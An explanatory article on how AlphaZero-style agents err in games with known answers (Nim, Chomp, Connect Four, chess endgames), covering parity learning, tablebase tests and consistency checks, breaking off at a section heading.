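A short formula gives the game value of every Nim position, so researchers can check an agent's answers directly instead of judging it by the games it wins. Zhou and Riis did this with AlphaZero-style agents trained on small Nim boards, in work first posted in 2022 and published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. On their largest board, the agent's Elo rating rose during training, but its value network ended up telling won positions from lost ones about as accurately as random guessing.

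### The formula for Nim

In Nim, whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write each heap size in binary and count the 1s in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in every column where this count is odd and a 0 where it is even. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 (1-3-5-5-9 for short), it works out like this:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
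| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1011 in binary, or 11 in decimal. The player to move loses against perfect play if the nim-sum is 0 and can win otherwise, so this position is a win.

The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap. If the nim-sum is 0, a move changes at least one digit of that heap, so at least one column goes from even to odd and the nim-sum is no longer 0. If the nim-sum isn't 0, the player to move can always make it 0. They find the leftmost odd column, choose a heap with a 1 in that column, and flip that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. A player who leaves a nim-sum of 0 after every turn will take the last counter, because the empty board has a nim-sum of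 0 and the opponent can never leave one.

In 1-3-5-5-9, the leftmost odd column is the 8s, and only the heap of 9 has a 1 there. Flipping its digits in the odd columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2. The only winning move is therefore to take 7 counters from the heap of 9. The other 22 legal moves lose.

### How Zhou and Riis trained and tested their agents

The smallest board starts with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board adds another of 13. A heap that starts with 9 counters can later hold any number from 0 to 9, so the five-heap board has 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 positions. The six-heap board has 46,080 positions, and the seven-heap board has 645,120.

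Each agent's policy and value networks shared a 128-unit LSTM (long short-term memory) layer, which reads its input one symbol at a time and carries memory from each symbol to the next. The input had a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each counter removed, and a −1 between heaps. The search ran 50 simulations per move on five heaps, 60 on six and 100 on seven. Training on five heaps ran for 500 rounds, and Zhou and Riis collected the self-play games in batches of 100.

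They calculated a self-play Elo rating for each new agent and separately tested the networks without search. The value network counted as right about a position if its output was positive for a win or negative for a loss, and the policy network counted as right if its top choice was a winning move. They tested the value network on all 3,840 five-heap positions and on 10,000 randomly chosen positions from each larger board.

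### Ratings and accuracy

| Heaps | Self-play Elo during training | Value network accuracy | Policy network against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rises quickly | About 90% | Much better |
| 6 | Rises more slowly | Just over 60% | Better, by a smaller margin |
| 7 | Rises, then stays flat after about 420 rounds | About 50% | Almost the same |

On seven heaps, the agent got better at beating earlier versions of itself, though its policy network picked winning moves hardly more often than chance. It could do this because the earlier versions were also bad at Nim. Zhou and Riis suggest that the agent had memorised moves for the positions it met most often, which can be enough to beat weak opponents. They describe Elo as their measure of whether an agent is a champion, but a champion has to get the best possible result against any opponent. Games against a perfect opponent would test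 this directly, and a perfect Nim player can be written in a few lines of code.

The network's 90% accuracy on five heaps is no better than answering "win" every time, because exactly one in ten positions is lost. The nim-sum of the first four heaps is between 0 and 7, the fifth heap can hold 0 to 9 counters, and the position is lost only if the fifth heap's size equals that nim-sum. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, points out that answering "win" is usually correct for random positions but doesn't help to find a move. The network's accuracy on the 384 lost positions alone would show how much it had learned.

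On the larger boards, the trained networks did far worse than a rule that always answers "win", which would score 92.5% and 93.6%. The likely reason is the training data. The eventual winner and loser alternate turns in a self-play game, so about half of the stored positions are labelled "win". The networks had no way to learn that wins are much more common among all legal positions.

These accuracies also describe the networks alone, but the agent chooses its moves by search. To measure the agent's error rate on five heaps, we would have to run its search from all 3,840 positions. At 50 simulations per position, that would take 192,000 simulations, far fewer than the four million that Zhou and Riis ran on a single position.

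### A winning move that search doesn't find

From the five-heap starting position, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, and the policy network gives this move a prior of 97.9%. If the opponent instead goes first and mistakenly takes 2 counters from the heap of 7, the agent faces 1-3-5-5-9, the position worked out above.

In this position, the policy network gives a prior of 97.4% to taking 8 counters from the heap of 9. That move loses, because the opponent can take the whole heap of 3 and leave two pairs of equal heaps. The correct move, taking 7, isn't among the network's top four choices.

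Zhou and Riis then gave the search much more time than the agent had in games. They did the same for a six-heap position, 1-3-3-5-4-10, where the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. The table shows the number of visits to the winning move, calculated from the percentages they report.

| Simulations | Visits to the winning move in 1-3-5-5-9 | Visits to the winning move in 1-3-3-5-4-10 |
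|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 1 | about 35,000 |
| 4,194,304 | about 9 | about 4.16 million |

In the five-heap position, the search tried the winning move once near the beginning and then not again for at least 65,000 simulations. The low prior only partly explains this, because the value network correctly rated taking 8 as bad, which should have shifted the search to other moves. The rest of the explanation is probably that the value network misjudged the position after the winning move. An accurate first estimate would have raised the move's score, and the search would soon have returned to it.

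The failure is remarkable because the problem is small. Only 2,880 positions can arise from 1-3-5-5-9, including itself. A program that worked backwards from the empty board would solve all of them in a fraction of a second. The tree search ran more than 1,400 simulations for each position and still missed the winning move.

In the six-heap position, the policy network was wrong but less confident, giving a probability of 47.4% to its top move, which loses. The search needed between 1,024 and 65,536 simulations to find the winning move. The agent used only 60 simulations per move in its games, so it would probably have missed this move as well.

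The seven-heap starting position has three winning moves: taking 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11, or 11 from the heap of 13. The policy network gave all 49 legal moves similar priors, and the value network rated all the resulting positions close to 0. After more than four million simulations, taking 7 from the heap of 11 had 1.15% of the visits and taking 11 from the heap of 13 had 0.65%, while an equal split would have given each legal move about 2%. Zhou and Riis incorrectly list the first winning move as taking 7 from the heap of 9, so their figures don't show how often the search visited the correct move.

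### Why parity is hard to learn

The parity of a row of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column. Changing a single digit changes the parity, whatever the other digits are.

We can see most of a Nim board and still have no information about who is winning. Suppose we cover the largest heap on the five-heap board. Whatever the other four heaps hold, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the hidden heap makes the position lost, so the chance of a loss is 10% whether or not we look at the visible heaps. In chess, by contrast, if half the board shows White a queen ahead, White is more likely to be winning.

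Zhou and Riis argue that neural networks learn well from partial clues of this kind and that Nim doesn't offer any. The second claim is slightly too strong for their boards. If we cover the smallest heap instead, and the other four have a nim-sum of 5, the hidden heap can't bring the nim-sum to 0, so the position must be a win. But whichever heap we cover, the visible heaps give no clue to the 1s digit of the full nim-sum, because half of each heap's possible sizes are odd and half are even. A player needs that digit as well as the others to choose a move.

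Networks can learn parity when the input is short. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) reports that an LSTM with only 16 units learned it perfectly for random rows of 20 digits. Longer rows are much harder. The paper cites a proof that, for uniformly random rows, the information available to the usual training methods shrinks exponentially with length. In the accompanying experiments, an ordinary network given rows of 30 digits did no better than guessing.

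The choice of training examples also matters. An LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 rows of exactly 50 digits but succeeded when the lengths varied between 1 and 50, apparently because it could learn from the short rows first. Self-play in Nim provides a similar mix of easy and hard examples, because the board empties as the game goes on.

But self-play also produces wrong labels. If a player in a winning position makes an error and loses, that position goes into the training data as a loss. To see how much this matters, Zhou and Riis trained LSTMs on parity with some labels deliberately wrong. With rows of 100 digits, the networks failed to learn when more than 5% of the labels were wrong. The seven-heap board is only 55 symbols long, so this result doesn't carry over directly. But choosing a move in Nim requires several parities, and the network first has to count the counters in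 each heap.

### Two control experiments

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on the five-heap board to find out whether parity was really the problem.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced both networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position and kept the rest of the training the same. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. They conclude that self-play with tree search can work on this board and that the network is the weak part.

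This is good evidence about the choice of moves. A table learns each position separately, so it doesn't need to find the rule that connects them. The network was probably large enough to memorise the answers, since an LSTM layer with 128 units has over 65,000 weights and the board has only 3,840 positions. The results do not show that tables would work on larger boards. A table has no information about positions the agent hasn't visited, and here its accuracy improved only as the agent visited more positions.

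The parity explanation fits the value results less well. The value table was about as accurate as the value network, but if parity were the obstacle, the table should have had a clear advantage here too, because deciding whether a position is won means deciding whether its nim-sum is 0. Zhou and Riis suggest that values are easier to generalise because the network outputs only one number. It may also matter that 90% of the positions are wins, so a network can score well by answering "win" most of the time, while there is no similar shortcut for choosing a move.

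The second experiment used a version of Nim in which parity doesn't matter. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left to take loses. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time, so that your supply lasts as long as possible. The agent used the same network design and board representation as before, and learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

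This makes a bug in the program unlikely, but the new game is easier for other reasons too. Taking one counter is a best move in every position, so the network needs almost no information about the board to choose one. A better comparison would be a game where the best move depends on the whole board but not on parity. One of Zhou and Riis's example positions is also a weak test. Each player has 8 counters left, and the player to move will lose whatever they do, so no move can be an error.

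### Could more training or a different network fix it?

Part of the failure on seven heaps may come from too little search and training. With 49 legal moves at the start, 100 simulations allow about two visits per move. Random games on this board last about 16 moves, so 500 rounds of 100 such games would contain about 800,000 positions. The board has 645,120 positions, only slightly fewer, and self-play visits many of them repeatedly. Both control experiments used five heaps, so they can't separate the effects of parity and limited data on seven.

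The type of network may also matter. Swapping two heaps doesn't change who is winning in Nim, but an LSTM reads the heaps in order and has to learn that the order is irrelevant. Zhou and Riis acknowledge this and suggest trying networks that ignore order. They tried several settings for how widely the search explores, and they also tried adding more LSTM layers, which often made training unstable. They didn't test newer variants of AlphaZero.

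An experiment by Riis gives stronger evidence that parity itself is hard to learn. It used 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and no self-play. Riis trained networks with two ordinary layers of 256 units on a million positions with every winning move correctly labelled. He gave them the heap sizes in binary, so they didn't have to count. A network that was given only the current position still chose a winning move only 8% of the time, about as often as a random player.

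Accuracy rose above 99.99% in a second network that was also given the position before the opponent's last move. This was possible because the earlier positions in the data always had a nim-sum of 0. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have a nim-sum of 0. If the opponent reduces the 5 to a 4, only the binary 1s digit changes. The agent can answer by flipping the 1s digit of another heap, such as by reducing the 3 to a 2, without working out the nim-sum of the whole board.

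But this method works only if the agent was winning before the opponent moved. It wouldn't help in 1-3-5-5-9, the position after the opponent's opening error, because the starting position has a nim-sum of 9. Riis also leaves open whether an agent could learn the method through self-play.

Riis also offers a theoretical explanation. He proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can't compute parity once the input is long enough. Such a network therefore can't play perfectly on every size of Nim board if it sees only the current position. He argues that adding a search of reasonable size wouldn't change this, but he only sketches the proof.

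The theorem doesn't explain the results on seven heaps, because it is about boards that grow without limit. It also covers networks like LSTMs only if they take a fixed number of steps, whereas the LSTM in the Nim agents takes one step per symbol, and so more steps on a larger board. Such a network could compute the parity of a row by remembering whether it had seen an odd or even number of 1s so far, but learning to do this was difficult.

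A network can represent the right answers even when self-play doesn't find them. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write out all the weights of a network for Nim from the rules, without any training. The network plays correctly in every position that can arise in the game.

In the other result, Riis trained a network to imitate four simple ways of playing. One of them always takes a single counter from the first heap that isn't empty. If both players do this, the game lasts as many moves as there are counters, so you can tell from the winner whether the total is odd or even. This gives the 1s digit of the nim-sum in binary. The other three take 2, 4 or 8 counters at a time where possible, and you can work out the remaining digits from their results. The program played out up to four games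 from each position and correctly identified the winner in all 2,000 test positions with 20 heaps. But Riis designed the four ways of playing himself, and he calls it an open problem whether self-play could discover them.

### What the Nim results say about other games

Zhou and Riis extend their conclusion to all impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. They rely on the Sprague–Grundy theorem, by which every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, as long as the last player to move wins. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to work out that size, which Riis notes varies widely between games. Even in Nim, some starting positions are easy. If the heaps come in equal pairs, the second player can win by copying every move on the matching heap. Whether agents have similar trouble in another impartial game, such as Chomp,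 therefore has to be tested separately.

Extending these results to chess and Go is even harder, because part of a chess or Go position usually gives some information about who is winning. Zhou and Riis also accept that search often corrects the network's mistakes in chess. They see a connection between their results and KataGo's losses to much weaker opponents, but the Nim experiments can't show that parity causes those losses.

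In a statement from Queen Mary University of London, Riis says that impressive performance alone doesn't prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. The five-heap agent, for example, is nearly perfect at choosing the winning first move, but an opponent can make one bad opening move and lead it into a position it misplays.

The paper also makes the much stronger claim that the problems with parity make expert play on large Nim boards "impossible" for this kind of agent. This goes beyond the experiments, which stopped at seven heaps, and elsewhere Zhou and Riis write that they are not trying to prove impossibility. A good next test would be to train a seven-heap agent with more search, many more games and a network that ignores the order of the heaps. If it still did no better than chance, limited training would be a much less likely explanation.

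## How do agents play other positions whose correct answer is known?

Few games have a formula as short as Nim's, but researchers can find the correct answer in some others. Connect Four is completely solved, a program can work out every Chomp position on moderately sized boards, and chess has tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Chess composers have also published puzzles with known solutions. Agents make errors in all of these, although search removes most of the errors in simple chess endings.

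### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on both games and checked their moves against an oracle.

In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangle and removing it, along with the whole block below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. An argument like the one for Hex shows that the first player can always force a win but, again, doesn't identify the winning move. If the second player had a winning reply to the removal of only the bottom-right square, the first player could have opened with that reply, because it removes the bottom-right square too.

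To find the correct answer, Kong and colleagues used a program that calculates Grundy numbers. The Grundy number of a position is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that isn't the Grundy number of any position one move away. When only the poisoned square is left, the number is 0. With one more square in the row, the player can move to a position numbered 0, so the number is 1. With two more squares, the player can reach positions numbered 0 and 1, so the number is 2. A position numbered 0 is lost for the player to move. From any other position, a move wins if it leaves the opponent a position numbered 0.

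The first player has an easy way to win on a square board, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving one row and one column of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves from the row in the column, and vice versa. Kong and colleagues show one game on a 9 by 9 board and one on a 10 by 10 board in which their standard agent did this. No such copying strategy works on a 9 by 10 or 10 by 11 board, and only one of the 110 possible first moves wins on the 10 by 11 board.

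For Connect Four, the oracle was an exact solver by Pascal Pons, which gives each move a score. The sign shows whether the move leads to a win, a draw or a loss, and a higher score means a faster win or a slower loss. A move matches the oracle only if it has the highest score available. This is a stricter test than avoiding errors, because a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mismatch.

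The agents played 60 games against themselves on each board, 20 for each of three training runs. Kong and colleagues also tested small sets of positions produced by random moves. In Chomp, they counted only positions with a winning move, so every mismatch in that game is an error.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the oracle in full games | Games without a mismatch | Matches in random positions |
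|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 61% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With oracle | 95% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 47% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With oracle | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Standard | 79% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With oracle | 85% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

The agents tested on Chomp and Connect Four are not champions, let alone experts. On both Chomp boards, the standard agent's first move was wrong in all 60 games. In Connect Four, the first mismatch came at about the second move on average.

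A game can end with the correct result even when both sides make serious errors, as in a Connect Four game that Kong and colleagues print move by move. The standard agent played both sides, and 8 of the 39 moves didn't match the oracle. Three of those only delayed a win or hastened a loss, but the other five changed the game value. The first player lost a winning position with the opening disc, since only the middle column wins, and the two sides then alternated errors. The first player still won, which is also the result of perfect play, so the five errors can't be detected from the result alone.

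In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the player to move would lose under perfect play, that player won. If the same happens in training games, the value network learns from wrong labels, as it did in Nim.

To train the agents "with oracle", Kong and colleagues looked up the best moves for positions from self-play and penalized the agents for giving those moves low priors. They did not change the search or the training of the value network. The penalty worked very well in Chomp and less well in Connect Four, where it delayed the first mismatch until about the sixth move. In their ICML abstract, they call the Connect Four result "near-perfect", which is hard to reconcile with a mismatch in every game.

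The oracle-trained agent on the 10 by 11 board made no errors in 60 games from the starting position but got 6 of 35 random positions wrong, which is close to the pattern of a champion that isn't an expert. The perfect record is limited evidence because the agent played itself. The first player always had a won position and the second player a lost one, so the games tested only the first player's replies to one opponent. On the 9 by 10 board, the same kind of agent got all 34 random positions right. By the 3/n rule, its true error rate on such positions could still be as high as about 9%.

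Kong and colleagues also tried showing the network the last three board positions. Riis had solved Nim with a similar change, but in Chomp the agents did no better and sometimes worse. One reason may be that a Nim move changes a single heap, while a Chomp move can change many rows. Riis also trained his network on correctly labelled positions, not on self-play.

These agents trained on only 7,000 self-play games in Chomp and 14,000 in Connect Four. By comparison, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained a Connect Four agent on 7.5 million games. The poor opening moves may therefore be due more to short training than to the method.

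### How chess endgame tablebases work

Anderson and colleagues, who used endgame tablebases to judge human players, describe how programmers build them backwards from finished positions.

The program first lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king, with either side to move. It marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. Any position with a move to one of these is a win in one move. If every legal move from a position leads to a win for the opponent, the position is lost. The program repeats these two steps, each time moving one turn further from the end, until it can't mark any more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

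Captures and promotions change the set of pieces on the board, so the tables for the resulting sets must already exist. For example, the table for king and queen against king must come before the one for king and pawn against king, because the pawn may become a queen. Free tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, as revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

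### Leela Chess Zero's errors in endings

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used such tables to test Leela Chess Zero. They included every position in nine endings with three or four pieces, except those where all moves lead to the same result, and counted mirror images once. They tested the network without search and with 400 simulations per move. The strong network was the best of its series up to May 2021.

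In three-piece endings, the strong network made five errors without search, all in king and pawn against king, and none with search. The table shows its errors in four-piece endings.

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Errors without search | Errors with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
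| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Both training and search clearly reduced errors. Across all rows, the policy network alone erred in 0.23% of positions, and a search of 400 simulations, which is small by tournament standards, reduced this to about one in 29,000. A much weaker network from early in the same training run erred in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with it.

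The errors that remained after search were mostly in positions where the consequences of a move lie far ahead. Haque and colleagues measured this distance by decision depth. For a won position, it is the number of moves until mate, counting both sides' moves. For a drawn position, it is the longest mate that a wrong move would allow. In queen against rook, search corrected every error at shallow depths. The drawn positions in this ending were also unusually hard. They made up only 3.4% of the total, and the network without search got about 2% of them wrong.

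Some of the remaining errors come from the value network rather than from low priors. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. All three had priors of about 30%, so the search examined each often. But the value network gave the drawing move 0.91 and the better of the winning moves 0.85, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to rank the winning move higher. When the value network is wrong, a small search can also replace a correct move with a worse one. In another position, the policy network's first choice was a winning pawn move, but after 1,600 simulations the search preferred a king move that only draws. It returned to the pawn move after about 2,700.

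Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, repeated the test with newer versions of Leela and Stockfish, which now also has a neural network. They set both programs to the same playing strength and included samples of five-piece endings. Without search, Leela made errors in 1.3% of won positions and 1.1% of drawn ones, compared with 1.5% and 1.7% for Stockfish. With 400 nodes of search, both programs made far fewer errors in the four groups of positions that the researchers retested.

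Some of the errors are in endings that people find easy. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Leela's network chose a wrong move in 1.1% of won positions. Stockfish made fewer errors there, but in 87% of those errors it could have captured the pawn. Leela's network also failed to win 173 of 18,081 positions with king and queen against king, an ending in which Haque and colleagues' strong network had made no errors. The two tests used different networks and settings, so this difference doesn't show that Leela got worse between 2021 and 2023. Leela has had many other networks since, which these counts don't cover.

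Leela can also look up tablebases during a game, so its opponents may never see these errors. No tablebases are available for positions with more than seven pieces, so testers have to look for inconsistencies in Leela's evaluations instead.

### Keeping a win without making progress

These tests count only errors, and a player can avoid every error and still not win. With king and rook against king, for example, most safe rook moves keep the win, so a player can move the rook back and forth without making an error and never give checkmate.

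White can't waste moves forever, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. White never needs more than 16 moves to mate with a rook, so White can waste up to 34 moves. After that, another wasted move may be an error because it may leave too few moves to mate. It is an error only if the position includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Sadmine and colleagues set this number to zero in all their positions, and Haque and colleagues leave open how often Leela would reach the limit.

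A value network that rates every won position close to +1 gives an agent little help in choosing moves that bring mate nearer. Leela's developers therefore added an output that predicts how many moves are left in the game.

Garrido Merchán tested two untrained networks whose weights a language model had written. The first used general rules about where the pieces should stand. It never stalemated the opponent, but it could force mate against every defence from only 8.7% of the 175,168 positions with king and rook against king. With a queen instead of a rook, the figure was 29%. The second network had the distance to mate for each position built in, and it forced mate from every position in both endings.

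### Composed and rare chess positions

Tablebases cover positions with few pieces, but composers have published thousands of harder puzzles with known solutions. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) tested Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, which the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. In a corrected version, White can force mate in 15 moves. White starts with a knight check on f6 and gives up that knight on the third move, despite already being behind in material.

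Leela examined 60 million nodes without finding the mate. It spent 92.5% of them on a knight capture on e3 and 7.4% on the correct first move. Its priors for these moves were 15.8% and 7.4%, respectively.

The search did explore the correct first move, giving it about 4.4 million visits. When Maharaj and colleagues played that move for Leela, the program found the mate after another 5.5 million. With the same split of visits between moves, a search from the original position would have needed about 74 million nodes to give the correct move 5.5 million visits. The difficulty comes later in the line, because the knight sacrifice looks bad until the search has covered the whole mating sequence.

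Stockfish solved the corrected puzzle after searching about 1.9 billion positions, which took 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Maharaj and colleagues estimate that Leela had 34 times as much computing power. But they chose one famously difficult puzzle, so their result doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

Zhou and Riis describe a real game in which Leela missed a forced mate in five against Stockfish. The policy network gave the first move of the mate, a rook move to c2, a prior of 16.5% and gave another rook move 35.9%. After a million nodes, the search still hadn't found the mate. Zhou and Riis call this a blind spot. But a prior of 16.5% is high enough for the search to try a move almost at once, so the move it overlooked was probably later in the mating sequence. Zhou and Riis note that a conventional search, which looks at all checks and replies a few moves deep, would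 typically find such a mate almost instantly.

In two other examples, search quickly corrected the policy network's mistake. The first is a mate in two that starts with a queen sacrifice. The network gave the sacrifice a prior of only 16% and an ordinary knight move 61%, but the search found the mate after 15 nodes.

The second is a pawn position built to imitate Nim, where the winner depends on a calculation related to parity. On the right side of the board, whoever has to move first loses. On the left, the pawns have a limited number of moves. Zhou and Riis compare these to heaps of 3 and 2 counters, from which a player may take one or two at a time. White wins by moving a pawn from c3 to c4. The policy network gave a losing pawn move a prior of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But the value network evaluated both moves correctly, and search found the winning move after three nodes.

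The position is therefore weak evidence that parity is a problem for Leela in chess. The comparison with Nim is also inexact, because the chess position has only one winning move, while in that version of Nim a player can also win by taking both counters from the heap of 2. A position with many more pawns would be a better test, because Leela can search this one almost to the end.

Training an agent on unusual positions can help it with them. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested AlphaZero on composed positions from the Penrose set, which contains drawn positions that chess programs tend to misjudge. A normally trained version misjudged these positions, while a version that also started self-play games from puzzles evaluated them much better. This suggests that the network could represent the right answers but had seen too few such positions.

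### A chess network on positions it had never seen

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled which positions were missing from training. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate the move Stockfish rated best in each of about 526 million positions from online games. The model never played itself and used no search, so the results don't carry over directly to AlphaZero-style agents.

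Before training, the researchers removed all positions that can arise only through promotion, such as those with three white queens or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these positions and on stranger ones, and checked whether its moves were legal, since nothing in the program prevented illegal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
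|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97% | 30% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| Many white knights and rooks against a lone king | 90% | 2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 68% |

The boards in the fourth row have up to 15 white knights. No game can produce that many, because White starts with two and has only eight pawns to promote.

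The last column compares players' moves with Stockfish's, and a different move isn't necessarily an error. With a dozen knights against a lone king, many moves keep the win, so a player could disagree with Stockfish on nearly every move without making an error. Starting positions also offer several good moves. The puzzles are a fairer comparison because each has only one good move, and the unfamiliar pieces lowered agreement there by just three percentage points.

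The illegal moves are clearer failures. Mészáros and colleagues found that every illegal move the network made in puzzles with promoted pieces was with a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king to capture. The network had learned how each piece moves but sometimes missed this restriction.

The drop was larger in full games. The network finished third in an ordinary chess tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, but fifth of six in Chess960. It was also prone to draws by repetition, because its input contains only the current position and not the earlier ones it would need to detect a repetition.

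Most legal chess positions contain promoted pieces, yet the positions the researchers removed made up less than 0.5% of the original data. The network's success on the puzzles shows it can generalise to some of the many legal positions with promoted pieces. But the puzzles came from real games, so they are weak evidence of how well it plays typical legal positions.

### Do errors follow rarity?

If agents learn from the positions they meet, we would expect them to do worst on the ones they rarely meet. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested this by counting how often AlphaZero-style agents saw each position in self-play. They ranked the positions from most to least common and found that

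frequency of the nth most common position ∝ 1/n^α,

with α between about 0.8 and 1. If α is 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. This pattern is known as Zipf's law, after a similar pattern in the frequency of words.

The way games branch roughly explains why a position's frequency is about proportional to 1/rank, where rank orders positions from most to least frequent. If both players choose at random among seven moves, each position after one move occurs in a seventh of the games. After two moves there are up to 49 positions, each in about one game in 49. The number of positions grows as fast as their frequency falls.

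Neumann and Gros then compared the value networks' estimates for Connect Four positions with the exact values from a solver. The error increased steadily as positions became rarer. This is surprising because the rarer positions were easier. They tend to come late in the game, and the solver needed far less time for them. Larger networks made smaller errors overall.

This is good evidence of a link, but it concerns value estimates, not moves. Search can often correct a bad estimate when few moves remain. Also, most of the positions the agents met occurred only once, and the analysis leaves out some of these.

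Grupen and colleagues found the same pattern in tic-tac-toe, where they could check every legal position. Their agent played optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value network was badly wrong in about 4% of positions, often confidently predicting a win in a lost position or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. When the researchers trained another agent on games that started from random legal positions, it made almost no such errors. This is stronger evidence that a lack of experience causes the errors.

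They also looked for badly judged positions in Connect Four by having an agent play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search ranked lowest. These games produced 52,768 different late positions with large value errors. This count shows how easily bad play leads to unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't measure how many moves the agent would get wrong. In tic-tac-toe, the policy network often chose the winning move even when the value network predicted a loss.

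Other results fit this pattern less well. Haque and colleagues found that Leela's network made more errors at decision depths with fewer positions, but they counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. In Oware, a seed-capturing board game, Neumann and Gros found that the largest networks got better at common late positions but worse at openings, even though openings were more common. The largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them. Neumann and Gros suggest that late positions are harder to forget because their results hardly change during training, while those of openings shift as the agent improves.

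A position can also be too hard for an agent even when it is very common in training. Every game of Chomp starts from the same position, so Kong and colleagues' agents played from it in all 7,000 of their training games. After standard training on the two rectangular boards, the agents still chose a losing first move every time.

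## How can mistakes be found when nobody knows the correct move?

For most positions in chess and Go, no solver, formula or tablebase gives the correct move. A tester could check an agent's moves with a stronger program, but the best agent has no stronger program to check it, and human experts can't reliably correct an agent that beats them all. Giving the same program more time usually makes its evaluations more accurate, but a blind spot can remain even after much more search.

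Some mistakes can be found by comparing an agent's evaluations of two positions known to have the same value, even if nobody knows what that value is. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to look for mistakes in Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. Software engineers call this kind of test metamorphic testing.

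### What a contradiction proves

A consistency check starts from a relation between positions that people can verify, and works out what it implies about their values. Fluri and colleagues write it as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Here x₁ and x₂ are positions and f(x) is the agent's evaluation of x. Whenever P is true of the positions, Q must be true of their real values, so the agent fails the check if P is true but Q is false of its evaluations.

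In Nim, for example, the order of the heaps makes no difference, so two positions that differ only in heap order must have the same value. If a network rates 1-3-5 as won and 3-1-5 as lost, we know it has made a mistake, even without the nim-sum formula. With the formula, we can also tell that the second rating is wrong, because the nim-sum is 7, which means the position is won. Chess and Go have no such formula, so when a check fails, we usually can't tell which of the two evaluations is wrong.

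The size of the disagreement puts a lower limit on the size of the mistake. If the agent's evaluations are a and b, and both positions really have the value v, then

|a − b| ≤ |a − v| + |b − v|,

so at least one evaluation is off by half the difference or more. On a scale from −1 to +1, a difference of more than 1 also means that the agent favours one side in the first position and the other side in the second.

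Passing a check is only weak evidence that a program rates positions correctly. A program that rates every position 0 would pass all the chess checks below, and so would one that makes the same mistake in both positions of every pair.

### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

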